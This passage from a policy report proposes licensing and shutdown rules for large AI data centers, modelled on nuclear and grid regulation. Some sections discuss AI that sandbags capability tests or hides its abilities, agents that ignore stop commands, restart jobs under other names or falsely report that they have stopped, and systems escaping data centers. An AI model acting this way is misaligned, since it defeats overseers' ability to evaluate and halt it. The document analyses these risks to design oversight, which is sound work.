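US reactor operators have long disliked having to start a shutdown within an hour whatever the fault. Mann (2021), in *Draft Traveler for NRC Feedback*, argued on behalf of an industry task force that most of the equipment whose failure triggers this requirement is on standby, so its failure does not disturb a running reactor, whereas a hurried shutdown stresses the plant and gives the crew more chances to make a mistake. Over ten years and about 1,000 reactor-years of operation, the specifications forced 52 immediate shutdowns, or roughly one per reactor every 19 years. Only about half of the shutdowns that crews began under LCO 3.0.3 were completed. Mann concluded that more time would often avoid a shutdown.

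The same figure also supports the old rule. If half the faults disappeared once a shutdown had begun, the deadline may have been a good way to get them repaired.

*Summary of November 13, 2024, Public Meeting with the TSTF* (Honcharik, 2024) reports that NRC staff asked the industry to consider a risk threshold above which a plant would still have to shut down, and to document each decision to keep running. The NRC approved a revised rule on January 13, 2026, according to the Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group's *Licensing Committee 2022+ Product Catalog* (2025, since updated). Operators now have six hours to assess the risk. If they find the risk acceptable and the fault was unplanned, they can wait up to 24 hours before starting to shut down.

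Each plant has to apply for the change. The Cook plant in Michigan and the Monticello plant in Minnesota applied this spring, according to the NRC's *Biweekly Notice* (2026). The agency has also published *Callaway Plant Unit 1, Application to Revise Technical Specifications to Adopt TSTF-585* (2026).

The nuclear industry's best argument against short deadlines is weaker for AI. Cooling a reactor is delicate, but pausing a training run at a checkpoint mostly just costs money. An AI license could therefore keep short deadlines for training and allow longer ones where hospitals or power companies depend on a finished model.

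Strict rules need exceptions. In 1982 Denton's office proposed letting operators depart from their licenses in an emergency when following the rules would endanger the public, and the current regulations in eCFR contain a similar exception. For less serious cases, NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* describes how staff can decline to enforce a limit during an unexpected, temporary breach. The operator is still violating its license, according to NRC guidance, but has the agency's agreement to continue.

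If a preset limit can be waived, an official might still give in to pressure. But the facility stops by default, and the official would have to sign a waiver to keep it running. That is harder than leaving a shutdown order unissued, as happened at Davis-Besse.

### Limits on the facility

Davis-Besse also shows how a preset limit can fail, since nobody could confirm the prohibited leak without shutting the plant down. A limit works only if the operator can measure the condition while the site is running.

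Most of a data center's own equipment passes that test. The limits below are examples, and a regulator would need trial runs to set the numbers.

| Condition the site must meet | Time to fix a fault | What stops if the fault remains |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10^24 FLOP of unlogged computing in any 30 days | Until the allowance runs out | Jobs that the log does not cover |
| Randomly chosen racks stop on command within a set time | 24 hours to repair and repeat the test | All racks with the same fault |
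| Controls on access to weights and on outgoing data work | None for transfers, 24 hours for repairs | Transfers at once, then jobs that use the weights |
| Every job on more than 1,000 chips matches a declaration | 1 hour | The undeclared job |
| Capability tests take place on schedule | 24 hours | The training run |

**The log feed.** Reactor licenses treat a loss of monitoring as a fault in itself. If all of a plant's leak monitors fail, the shutdown requirement in LCO 3.0.3 takes effect immediately, although people at the 2024 meeting cited this as an obviously low-risk condition. A broken log feed is also more often caused by a bad software update than by deliberate concealment, but the regulator cannot tell which while the feed is down.

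A fixed repair time would let the largest sites do too much computing without logs. In ten hours, our 100-megawatt site could do about 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. Colossus 2 could do as much in 38 minutes. An allowance in FLOP gives larger sites less time for repairs. Counting unlogged computing over 30 days also prevents a company from hiding a training run inside a series of short outages.

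**The shutdown test.** Nuclear engineers can do some tests of control rods, which absorb neutrons to stop the chain reaction, without shutting down the reactor. In the template, the crew moves each withdrawn rod at least ten steps every 92 days to show that it isn't stuck. Before restarting a reactor that has been opened, the crew also times each rod's fall, which should take no more than 2.2 seconds. A data center could similarly test the shutdown of a few racks each week and rehearse a full shutdown less often.

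The test result is easy to measure, and false alarms should be rare because a rack either stops or keeps drawing power. The obvious way for an operator to cheat is to test racks that are idle or freshly serviced, so the regulator should choose which racks to test at short notice.

The right response to a failed test is less obvious, because the site would have to shut down with the controls that have just failed. If a reactor's control rods leave too little shutdown margin, the crew uses a second method and adds boron, which absorbs neutrons, to the cooling water. Engineers must also normally calculate the margin as if the most powerful rod were stuck outside the core. An equivalent rule for AI would require a site to be able to stop without its most important shutdown control, perhaps by cutting power to the racks.

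The license should require the protections for model weights to be working, which a test can establish before any theft. A rule that requires a stop when somebody steals the weights is nearly useless, since the operator may never find out and stopping the chips does not bring the copy back. It would also punish companies for looking for thefts.

A limit on outgoing data is one example. If the racks holding an unreleased model could send out only ten megabits per second in total, stealing a one-terabyte model would take nine days instead of 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second. Any traffic above the limit would be a measurable breach. The limit would be harder to apply to racks that serve the public, because their legitimate traffic could easily exceed it. A patient thief could still succeed, especially if the company had compressed the weights.

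**Undeclared training.** The site can count the chips in a job precisely, but finding out what they are doing is harder and depends on how the operator makes its logs. A developer could describe a training run as inference. It could also split the run into jobs of 999 chips each, so the limit should apply to the total chips across linked jobs from one customer.

False alarms could be frequent. If a site runs 500 jobs a day and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000, it will produce about 180 false alarms a year. Stopping all of Colossus 2 for a day each time would cost about $3.6 billion a year, at the $20 million a day estimated earlier. Pausing only the suspicious job until someone has checked it would cost far less, especially if the check takes an hour.

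### Limits on the model

A capability threshold would require the developer to pause training when a model becomes too good at something dangerous, such as breaking into computers. Such capabilities are closer to what the public cares about than a broken log feed, but they are much harder to measure.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes chips that would require regular capability tests during training and halt it if the score is too high. The paper acknowledges that a developer might train the model to do badly on the tests, and that preventing this is an open problem. It is also difficult to check the training for such tricks without exposing the developer's secrets. More simply, a developer could test the model without the tools or instructions that would bring out its best performance.

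*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) objects that tests for known dangers miss unknown ones. It proposes a pause when the computing that goes into a model reaches a threshold, because that measure is objective and available before the model becomes dangerous. It would use broad capability tests to adjust the threshold over time, lowering it when a new model matches an older one's performance with less computing.

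A fixed limit on training computation avoids the problem of measuring a model's abilities, but two models trained with the same amount of computation can have very different abilities. The limit would therefore stop some harmless runs and miss a dangerous model that a clever team had trained with less computation. Fixed limits also become outdated quickly. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP as a typical initial ceiling in regulatory proposals, and training Grok 4 took 50 times as much.

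A license could use the amount of computing to decide when to test a model instead of when to stop training it. Suppose the developer had to test the model at 10^25 FLOP and again each time the total doubled. A run the size of Grok 4's would include six tests. The regulator might not fully trust the scores, but it could easily check whether the tests had happened on time. It could also treat a missed test as a failed one, much as the NRC does, so that the developer could not avoid a pause by skipping a test.

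A high score should still lead to a pause, but only if a second test with new questions confirms it. If each test has a 2 percent chance of wrongly showing a dangerous ability, pausing after any single high score would give an 11 percent chance of at least one needless pause across six tests. Requiring the second test would reduce that to about 1 in 400, provided the two tests don't share the same flaw. The pause should last a few days while outside experts examine the model, since two high scores are too little evidence to justify closing the building.

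None of this would catch a model that deliberately hides what it can do. Restarting after a pause should therefore require more than a lower score on the same test, since a lower score can mean either that the model has become safer or that it has learned to fail the test.

### Permission that runs out

All these limits rely on the operator to stop when it should. A stronger version would make the chips stop automatically unless someone renewed their permission. Al Ramiah and colleagues include this idea, called offline licensing, in their plan for a worldwide "pause button".

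Such a license would start as a short digital message from an issuer, probably the regulator. The message would identify the chip and state how much computing the chip could do, and by what date. The issuer would sign the message with a secret key. The chip would store the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. With that key, the chip could verify the license without an internet connection.

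A small security processor beside the AI chip would then count the chip's operations. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed does about 10^21 operations in 30 days, so a month's license might allow that many. The count would still limit use if the operator set the clock back. When the count or the time ran out, the security processor would block the chip. To renew, the operator would ask for another signed message, and the issuer could first check that the site's logs and shutdown tests were up to date. The chip would have to accept each message only once, or the operator could keep reloading an old license.

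*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a security processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a sealed enclosure, and can enforce rules that the issuer changes later. The processor blocks the chip if the operator fails to install a regular update, for example every three months. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the processor erases its secret keys and, optionally, destroys the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

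Three months is too long to wait for a halt. A 10^26 FLOP run takes 41 days at the 100-megawatt site, so a company that had just updated its chips could finish two such runs before the chips stopped. The issuer could shorten the interval, but a company resisting an order would be unlikely to install the update that did so.

### What exists already

Some of the parts are already on sale, including Nvidia chips with confidential computing, which encrypts data inside the hardware and can prove some facts about what the chip is running. In April 2025 this did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support them. A license for large training runs would need that support. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) also points to open-source security projects that engineers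 could build on, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra.

A complete system was further away. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues found no working prototype of enforcement built into AI chips, and Al Ramiah and colleagues conceded that not all of the hardware mechanisms were ready for use. Aarne and Petrie warned that designers of commercial security features usually plan for attackers weaker than a hostile government. Even if new chips had perfect enforcement, existing chips would still lack it, including those at Colossus 2, which are equivalent to about a million H100s.

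For those, a regulator could require the software that assigns jobs to check for a current license. A determined company could remove the check from machines it controls, but the removal would leave evidence for inspectors. This would be a weaker lock, but a good software team could start building it now.

### When the key is lost

Expiring licenses would remove the regulator's temptation to delay, because the chips would eventually stop if it did nothing. They would also make the issuer a single point of failure. If it lost its only key, no chip could renew its license, and every data center that depended on the issuer would shut down within weeks, including those that had followed every rule. A thief who copied the key could issue unlimited licenses. Someone who controlled the issuer could refuse to renew a rival's licenses or demand a ransom from everyone.

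The simplest protection against accidental stops is to renew early. If chips get a new 30-day license whenever 15 days remain, the issuer can be offline for up to 15 days before any chip stops. But if the issuer deliberately refuses to renew a chip's license, that chip will also keep running for at least 15 days. However long the license lasts, the minimum delay in an emergency equals the length of outage the chips are protected against. Expiry is therefore poorly suited to emergencies, and better suited to dealing with a company that has ignored a halt order.

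Splitting the issuer's authority would protect against both lost and stolen keys. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a group of governments could control the rules. If any three of five issuers could approve a license, chips would keep running even if two issuers lost their keys, and a criminal would need three keys to approve a false license. Requiring all five to agree would make forgery harder, but would let any one of them shut everybody down by withholding approval.

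The hardware could also contain a hidden flaw. Aarne and Petrie worry that one group of countries might exploit a weakness in the licensing mechanism to restrict another group's chips. They suggest putting two security processors in each device, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. They argue that the added expense, an increase from, say, 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost, would not make the idea impractical. A second processor would prevent either side from secretly using a back door, but an accidental fault in one processor could also lock the chip.

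Aarne and Petrie also propose keeping existing rules in force longer when the approvers disagree, and setting baseline rules to fall back on. One possible baseline rule is a maximum cluster size. If a lapsed license still let up to 72 H100s work together, a hospital could keep using a finished model during a dispute between governments. But a 10^26 FLOP training run on those chips would take about 110 years.

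## Shutting down and restarting a large cluster

Shutting down a site, whether because of an order or a breach of a preset limit, means turning off hundreds of thousands of chips. The shutdown procedure should end the dangerous work early, preserve the evidence and leave the site in a state that an outsider can check. If the site draws a gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, the procedure must also avoid destabilizing the power grid.

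### The order of the steps

The sequence below is an illustration for a halt of the whole site.

1. Authenticate the order. The shift manager calls the regulator back on a number agreed in advance and checks a code, because a forged order could shut down a rival or cut off a hospital. During the call the site blocks large outgoing transfers, so that nobody copies a model in the meantime.
2. Stop accepting new jobs. Otherwise the software that assigns work will refill each chip as soon as it becomes free.
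3. Save a checkpoint, unless the order says to skip it.
4. End the training runs.
5. Move essential services. Their users switch to another site that already has a copy of the same finished model, so no weights have to leave this one.
6. Isolate the network. Staff disconnect the outside data lines, so that agents cannot reach other computers and nobody can restart a job remotely. Moving the essential users needs those lines, which is why this step comes later.
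7. Cut power to the chips but leave the cooling and storage on. The coolant has to carry away the remaining heat, and the storage holds the checkpoint and the logs.
8. Seal the equipment. Staff lock the circuit breakers open and attach seals that show if anyone has tampered with them.
9. Confirm the stop by sending the regulator the meter readings and a list of the seals.

If agents at the site are already attacking other computers, staff should isolate the network first, even though this also cuts off legitimate users.

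Skipping the checkpoint loses only the computing done since the last one. On the earlier estimate of $20 million a day, Colossus 2 costs its owner about $820,000 an hour. If the developer saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a run that used the entire site would therefore lose at most about $410,000 of computing. An official should be willing to impose that loss if the model might be interfering with the shutdown, or if another saved copy would itself be dangerous.

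### Pulling the plug

In an emergency, staff can open the breakers and skip the other steps. Speed is the only advantage.

| | Orderly stop | Emergency power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop a one-gigawatt site | About an hour | Seconds, once someone opens the breakers |
| Work lost | Little or none | Everything since the last checkpoint |
| Hardware | Little risk | Some parts may fail to restart, and half-written files may be damaged |
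| Evidence | Logs, checkpoint and a copy of the chips' memory if staff make one | Only what was already in storage |
| Power grid | Demand falls gradually | Up to a gigawatt of demand disappears at once |

The evidence lost in a shutdown could matter more than the lost work. A chip loses the contents of its working memory when the power goes off, and these may include an agent's latest instructions and plans. Investigators would badly want those after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

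The emergency switch must cut backup power to the racks but leave the cooling pumps running. If it disconnected only the grid, the batteries and then the generators would take over, so it has to open the breakers between the backup system and the racks.

Barnett and colleagues think that shutting down an AI system confined to data centers is relatively straightforward technically. It becomes much harder once copies have spread to personal computers. Investigators would first have to find the machines, perhaps by tracing internet addresses, which could prove impossible. The paper suggests studying last resorts such as shutting down parts of the power grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and using cyberweapons. Barnett and colleagues are unsure that any of these would work.

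A blackout seems an especially poor tool, since it would cut power to homes while data centers with diesel generators kept running. Barnett and colleagues also suggest making it harder for an escaped system to spread, for example by having cloud companies check their customers' identities. A license could require those checks, but the license's shutdown procedure is useful mainly before the system escapes the data center.

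### Keeping the controls away from the AI

Operators normally stop a job by sending a command to the software that manages the cluster. An AI agent that helps administer that software could ignore the command, restart the job under another name or falsely report that the job had stopped. OpenAI's agents have already got around one set of restrictions, and Barnett and colleagues warn that software for monitoring and restricting AI work may be easier to subvert than other methods.

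The power controls should therefore be on a separate network, or on none. A person in the electrical room could turn a key that opens the breakers through a dedicated wire. The meters that confirm the stop and the telephone line for authenticating orders need the same separation. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the power grid, already recommends some of this. Its voluntary guideline *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) advises separating the networks that run a large site's electrical equipment from its ordinary computer networks. NERC is worried about hackers, but the same separation would also help against an AI agent.

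A remote switch in a government office would be faster than a key, but it would also be an attractive target, because anyone who gained access could turn off several gigawatts at once. Having a person at the site turn the key takes a few minutes longer and avoids that danger. Because this person works for the licensee, the license should also let an official turn the key if the staff refuse.

### Who guards the weights

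Deleting a dangerous model can't be undone if the halt turns out to have been a mistake. Storing it might seem less safe, but investigators need the weights to reproduce what the model did and to test a proposed fix. They also need the logs to find out where copies went. A company that had broken its license might welcome the loss of both, since they could be evidence against it.

No custodian for the weights is ideal. The company might quietly restart the model, and a government might want to use it, particularly if it was good at hacking. One compromise would be to leave the weights encrypted in the sealed building and divide the key among the company, the regulator and a court. Any two parts would unlock the weights, so neither the company nor the regulator could run the model alone.

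The logs take up much less space, so the regulator can copy them immediately. The operator should also hand over a cryptographic fingerprint of every saved file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. The order should require the company to list any backups it keeps elsewhere, although nobody could be certain that the list was complete.

### What a sudden stop does to the grid

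Power stations have to generate almost exactly as much electricity as customers are using. When a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, the surplus pushes up the grid's frequency and voltage, which can damage equipment and cause further failures.

On July 10, 2024, data centers in Virginia disconnected about 1,500 megawatts of load from the grid within a minute and a half. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces this to a failed lightning arrester on a high-voltage line. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, and the fault caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. Some data centers had controls that counted the dips and switched to backup power after three in a minute. About 1,260 megawatts disconnected on the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours, because those controls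 kept the sites on backup until staff reconnected them by hand.

The grid remained stable, with its frequency rising from 60 to 60.047 hertz and settling in about four minutes. Operators switched off some equipment to lower the voltage.

A much larger event followed on July 22, 2026, according to PJM, which runs the regional grid that includes Virginia. A fault on a single power line led data centers to cut their demand by about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4 percent of the region's total. Most of that demand disappeared at once, which raised the voltage and drove a second group of data centers onto backup power. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes.

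If a large grid can survive that without warning, it can probably survive an emergency cut at a single gigawatt-scale site, especially if someone calls the grid operator first. An official who believes that a model is escaping should not delay a shutdown out of concern for the grid. Still, the second wave in Virginia suggests that a sudden stop could push neighboring data centers off the grid too. Stopping many sites together would be far more dangerous. PJM already serves around 10 gigawatts of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30 gigawatts more by 2030 (PJM 2026). An order that covered all of them would have to stagger the shutdowns.

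Since the 2024 event, NERC has also asked large sites, through its voluntary guideline, to limit how fast their demand changes, keep a contact available at all hours and respond promptly to grid operators' instructions. The guideline suggests dividing a site into blocks that can be shut off separately, which would be just as useful for halting one customer's work.

In May 2026 NERC issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It asks grid companies to find out how quickly each data center's demand can rise and fall, and whether the site is used for AI training, inference or something else. It also asks them to give data centers instructions when necessary to prevent an emergency. Grid companies had to report on their progress by August, but they face no penalty for ignoring the recommendations.

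*Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) describes proposed NERC standards that would bind computing sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above. The standards passed their final ballot in October but still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to the federal regulators in November. PJM's rules would require data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances. PJM plans to develop limits later on ramp rates, the speed at which demand may change.

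The new rules mostly aim to stop data centers from disconnecting from the grid without being asked. An AI license would require them to be able to disconnect on request. Because the same electrical settings affect both kinds of disconnection, regulators should write the two sets of rules together.

### Texas can already cut data centers off

A 2025 Texas law, SB 6, lets the state's grid operator, ERCOT, remotely disconnect data centers and other large users when the grid is under extreme stress. People call this power a "kill switch", according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*.

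The mandatory cuts apply to customers that connect to high-voltage lines after December 31, 2025, unless their work is critical, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. Where feasible, the utility must consult the customer to coordinate the reduction. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Large Load Demand Management Service* (2026), requires a protocol for these cuts and any necessary equipment to be in place before the customer connects. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025), which compares utilities' requirements, found that ERCOT's own rules also call for remotely operable disconnect switches that can isolate a large site.

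Texas has therefore settled several matters that an AI halt law would have to settle, including who gives the instruction and when the equipment goes in. But the purpose of SB 6 is to save electricity. Another provision, in the text published by the Texas Legislature, lets ERCOT have a large customer either reduce its load or start its backup generators. Both relieve the grid, but the generators would let a training run continue. The law also creates a separate program that gives customers of 75 megawatts or more at least 24 hours' notice, according to Foley's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*. A day's notice is reasonable before a heat wave, but it would be far too slow for stopping an AI system that is breaking into other computers.

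### A timeline for one gigawatt

Limits on ramp rates, or how fast a site's power demand may change, could make an orderly stop much slower than the computing requires. California ISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026), from the state's main grid operator, would limit changes in a large site's demand to 20 megawatts a minute, averaged over ten minutes, during planned shutdowns as well as normal running. The proposal lists the same figure for ERCOT and for Southern Company, a utility group in the southeastern United States. It lists 30 megawatts a minute for the transmission company ATC and 10 for the grid operator in Alberta, Canada.

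A training run that ends normally could easily break such a limit. The chips in a large run work in step, so they all go idle together, and demand can fall by hundreds of megawatts in seconds. The site could avoid this by running harmless filler calculations on the idle chips and switching them off in stages. Batteries could absorb the surplus power instead, but a gigawatt site would need about 400 megawatt-hours of storage.

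The illustrative timeline below assumes a ramp rate of 20 megawatts a minute and a checkpoint of 10 terabytes. If the storage can write 100 gigabytes a second, saving the checkpoint takes 100 seconds. The other times are guesses that a site would have to correct through drills.

| Minutes after the order | What the staff do | Power from the grid at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Block large transfers, authenticate the order, warn the grid operator, stop new jobs | 1,000 MW |
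| 10 to 12 | Save a checkpoint, end training, start filler work | 1,000 MW |
| 12 to 30 | Move essential users, switch off the first racks, then disconnect the outside data lines | 640 MW |
| 30 to 60 | Switch off the remaining racks | 40 MW |
| 60 to 120 | Seal the breakers, check racks and meters, confirm the stop | 40 MW |

Training ends after 12 minutes, although the last chips stay powered for an hour. Turning off the racks takes 48 minutes in this example, but would take 32 minutes at ATC's limit and 96 minutes at Alberta's.

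Filler work is acceptable only if the staff still trust the software that runs it. If they suspect that an AI system has taken over the cluster, they should cut the power and accept the disturbance to the grid. The law needs to permit this explicitly. California's draft exempts automatic responses to electrical faults from its ramp limit but does not mention government orders, so a company that obeyed an urgent order to halt could violate the limit.

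### Confirming the stop from outside

Grid companies are well placed to verify that a site has halted because they measure its power independently of the licensee. The California proposal would have large sites stream detailed measurements to the grid's owner in real time. A regulator with access to the same data could see the load fall within seconds.

A low reading on the grid's meters does not prove that the chips have stopped. In both Virginia events, the meters stopped registering the data centers' demand because the facilities had switched to backup power. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, explains in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that a facility can keep computing through this switch without losing a single transaction. The regulator therefore needs meters on the batteries and generators too. Generators that run for days also use a lot of fuel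 and give off heat, which outsiders may notice.

The 40 megawatts left at the end of the timeline are meant for storage, cooling and lighting, but they could power about 29,000 H100s, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in roughly 100 days. Builders should put the chips on separate circuits with their own meters. When the breakers are open, those meters should read zero, and any other reading needs an explanation.

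Power readings are less useful when an order stops one training run and lets the rest of the site continue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says it would probably be difficult to identify the type of work from power consumption if a government was trying to disguise it. A company might be easier to catch, but the regulator would do better to have the affected racks switched off. It would then need the workload log to check that the job had not moved to other racks.

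### Drills

Rehearsing a full shutdown costs least before the site opens. NERC's alert already recommends testing new data centers at full load and at no load where possible, with the computing equipment installed and working. An AI regulator could attend and time how long the site takes to go from full load to no load.

Sites change after they open, so the license should require further drills, as the British amendment would have done. Every month, staff could practice authenticating an order, sometimes at night, and once a year they could shut down the whole site. Stopping Colossus 2 for six hours would waste about $5 million, less than 0.1 percent of its yearly cost on the earlier estimate. Disruption to customers would add to the cost, though the company could combine the drill with planned maintenance. The staff on duty don't need to be told the date in advance, as long as the grid operator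 is.

A drill is more useful if it includes failures, such as a manager who does not answer the phone, a breaker that sticks, or a screen that wrongly reports racks as off. A team of hackers could play an AI agent with administrator access and try to keep one job running. The written plan should not be stored on any computer that the site's AI systems can read.

Officials need practice as well. The operators of Davis-Besse knew how to shut down a reactor, and the delay came from the NRC. GridEx, an exercise the electricity industry holds every two years, simulates coordinated physical and cyber attacks on the grid. NERC's guideline suggests that large sites encourage their staff to take part. Adding a halt at several data centers to this exercise would show whether the AI regulator and the grid operators could agree in time on the order of shutdowns.

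### Restarting

Restarting the machines is fairly quick. At 20 megawatts a minute, a gigawatt site would take 50 minutes to return to full power, plus time to test the equipment. The site should coordinate the restart with the grid operator, because a sudden rise in demand can disrupt the grid as much as a sudden drop. ERCOT's new rules for large computing sites cover the return to normal operation for this reason, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*. Zahedi and colleagues note that the Californian utility PG&E already requires large customers to get permission from its control center before they reconnect.

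The decision to restart is harder. In the halt clause sketched earlier, an order to stop a whole site lapses after three days unless the regulator and a judge renew it. The company should be able to restart sooner if it meets conditions written into the order, which should depend on the reason for the halt. If agents had escaped, the company would have to explain how, close the route and let outside testers try to use it again. If staff had ignored an alarm, the company would have to show that someone competent would answer the next one. The regulator is best placed to decide whether the conditions have been met because it has the technical staff, but the company should be able to go to court if the regulator refuses to let it restart.

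The site can also reopen in stages. Finished models that had nothing to do with the incident could return to service first, followed by unrelated training runs. The suspect run should restart last, from a checkpoint that testers have examined. Going back to an earlier checkpoint is a good solution if the model acquired the dangerous behavior recently, but testers may not be able to tell when that happened.

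Without a fixed list of conditions for restarting, a temporary stop can last for years. In March 1979, the core of Unit 2 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. Unit 1, the plant's other reactor, was undamaged and already down for refueling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered it to stay shut while the agency held hearings on whether the company could run it safely. In 1981, investigators learned that some operators had cheated on their licensing exams, and the hearings reopened to consider the cheating. Unit 1 did not restart until October 1985.

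The NRC had reasons to be careful, since the same company ran both reactors and the cheating cast doubt on its staff. But the closure lasted six and a half years, though no one had decided at the start that it should last that long. The same delay would be worse for an AI company, because if Colossus 2 loses its value over five years, as in the earlier estimate, it would be worthless before it reopened.

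A halt order could guard against this by barring the regulator from adding conditions without new evidence of danger at the site. Doubts about the company's honesty or competence might still justify a long closure, but the regulator should then have to bring a separate case to suspend or revoke the license, with its own evidence and deadline.

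## Inspection rights

A shutdown needs a witness who does not work for the licensee to check the seals on the breakers, choose the racks for a shutdown test and find out whether a halted job has moved to other chips. The license's inspection right lets the regulator send that person. The clause must specify how much notice inspectors give, what they may examine and what the licensee may withhold. Nuclear and telecommunications regulators have answered these questions differently.

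### Resident inspectors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States, and they work there every day. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.70, requires the company to let them in and give them a rent-free office with heat, light and cleaning, where nobody can watch or overhear them. The rule suggests 250 square feet for a plant with one reactor. Once inspectors have shown identification and met the plant's ordinary security and safety requirements, they get "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees. At power reactors, staff may not warn anyone that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

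An AI license should copy the ban on warnings of inspections, because an operator can stop a job on a cluster much faster than an inspector can walk to the racks.

The resident inspectors share the work with visiting specialists. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026), the NRC's executive director for operations, put routine inspections at about 2,000 hours a year for a typical two-reactor site, or roughly one full-time job. King proposed cutting them by 38 percent.

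| Inspection area | Hours a year | Proposed hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| How the company handles problems and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The NRC's commissioners voted on March 25, 2026 to scale back its Reactor Oversight Process, and inspectors will work remotely where documents and interviews are enough (NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*). Resident inspectors will lose five inspection procedures, on the ground that these had seldom found problems, and keep eight (Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026)).

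The commissioners also changed parts of King's plan. King had wanted to make the team inspection of how companies find and fix their own problems part of the residents' work, but the commissioners kept it as a team inspection and made it smaller and less frequent. Engineering inspections will happen every three years instead of every year, which reduces them from 175 hours a year to about 58, according to NRC slides. The final total may therefore differ from 1,245 hours, though NRC (2026) still estimated the overall cut at 38 percent.

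Congress and President Trump had both told the NRC to reduce the burden on plants, and the agency could cite the plants' record in support. Events that could have led to an accident have fallen by about 60 percent in 25 years, and emergency shutdowns have roughly halved since the early 2000s. But the plants improved while inspectors spent about 2,000 hours a year at each site, so the trend does not show that 1,245 hours would have been enough. King acknowledged that without large teams studying a plant's design in depth, the NRC may miss some hidden problems. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety problems. King's paper also recommends fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, which ate through the reactor lid at Davis-Besse.

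The same paper contains some evidence in favor of resident inspectors. Over ten years, inspectors recorded 972 findings about how companies handle their own problems. Only 12 were serious enough for a "White" rating, one step above the lowest, and the big team inspection every two years found none of those 12. King concluded that inspectors are more likely to notice serious failings during their daily work. But 12 is a small number, and daily work should find more because inspectors spend far more time on it than on team visits. Resident inspectors can also miss serious problems. Davis-Besse had them in 2001, and they did not discover the corrosion.

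Resident inspectors are affordable at a frontier-scale cluster. At $300 an hour, 2,000 hours of inspection a year would cost $600,000, which is less than Colossus 2 loses in one idle hour on the earlier estimate. Recruiting inspectors would be harder than paying them, because AI companies would be competing for the same people.

The NRC is also giving up some control over drills. Until now it has led exercises in which a mock attack force tests a plant's guards. In April the commissioners decided to phase these out by 2028 and let the companies lead exercises while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The NRC says the wider security changes will let it focus on a plant's overall performance with about half the resources. Congress had required agency-led exercises after the attacks of September 11, 2001,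 and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objects that their independence made them valuable.

NRC staff had also proposed to stop labeling the results "effective" or "ineffective" because the labels encouraged a win-or-lose mentality (Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026)). Whatever the merits for guards, dropping the labels would be a mistake for a data center's shutdown drill, which has a clear result. A licensee could run its own monthly practice drills, but the regulator should choose the scenario for the yearly shutdown drill and publish whether the site passed.

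### How much notice to give

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It needs the consent of governments, so its inspectors have weaker rights than the NRC's. Many countries have accepted the Additional Protocol, an agreement based on a model text the agency drew up in 1997. Under it, the IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' notice before visiting a location. Inspectors who are already at a nuclear site for another inspection can visit a different building there on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases.

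A day's notice is tolerable for uranium inspections because uranium leaves traces that a cloth swab can pick up long after someone has moved it. A training run leaves much less evidence. Within 24 hours, a company could end the run, send the checkpoint elsewhere and edit the logs, and the chips would look the same as before.

A full rack of current AI chips weighs more than a ton and has coolant pipes attached, so moving 80 racks overnight would be difficult and conspicuous. A license could therefore give the operator a day's notice before inspectors count hardware, but no notice before they check what the chips are doing.

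Countries can also refuse an individual IAEA inspector. An AI company might reasonably want the same right if the regulator sent someone who used to work for a competitor. The license could let a replacement arrive on the same day, to keep companies from using objections to delay inspections.

### Telecommunications

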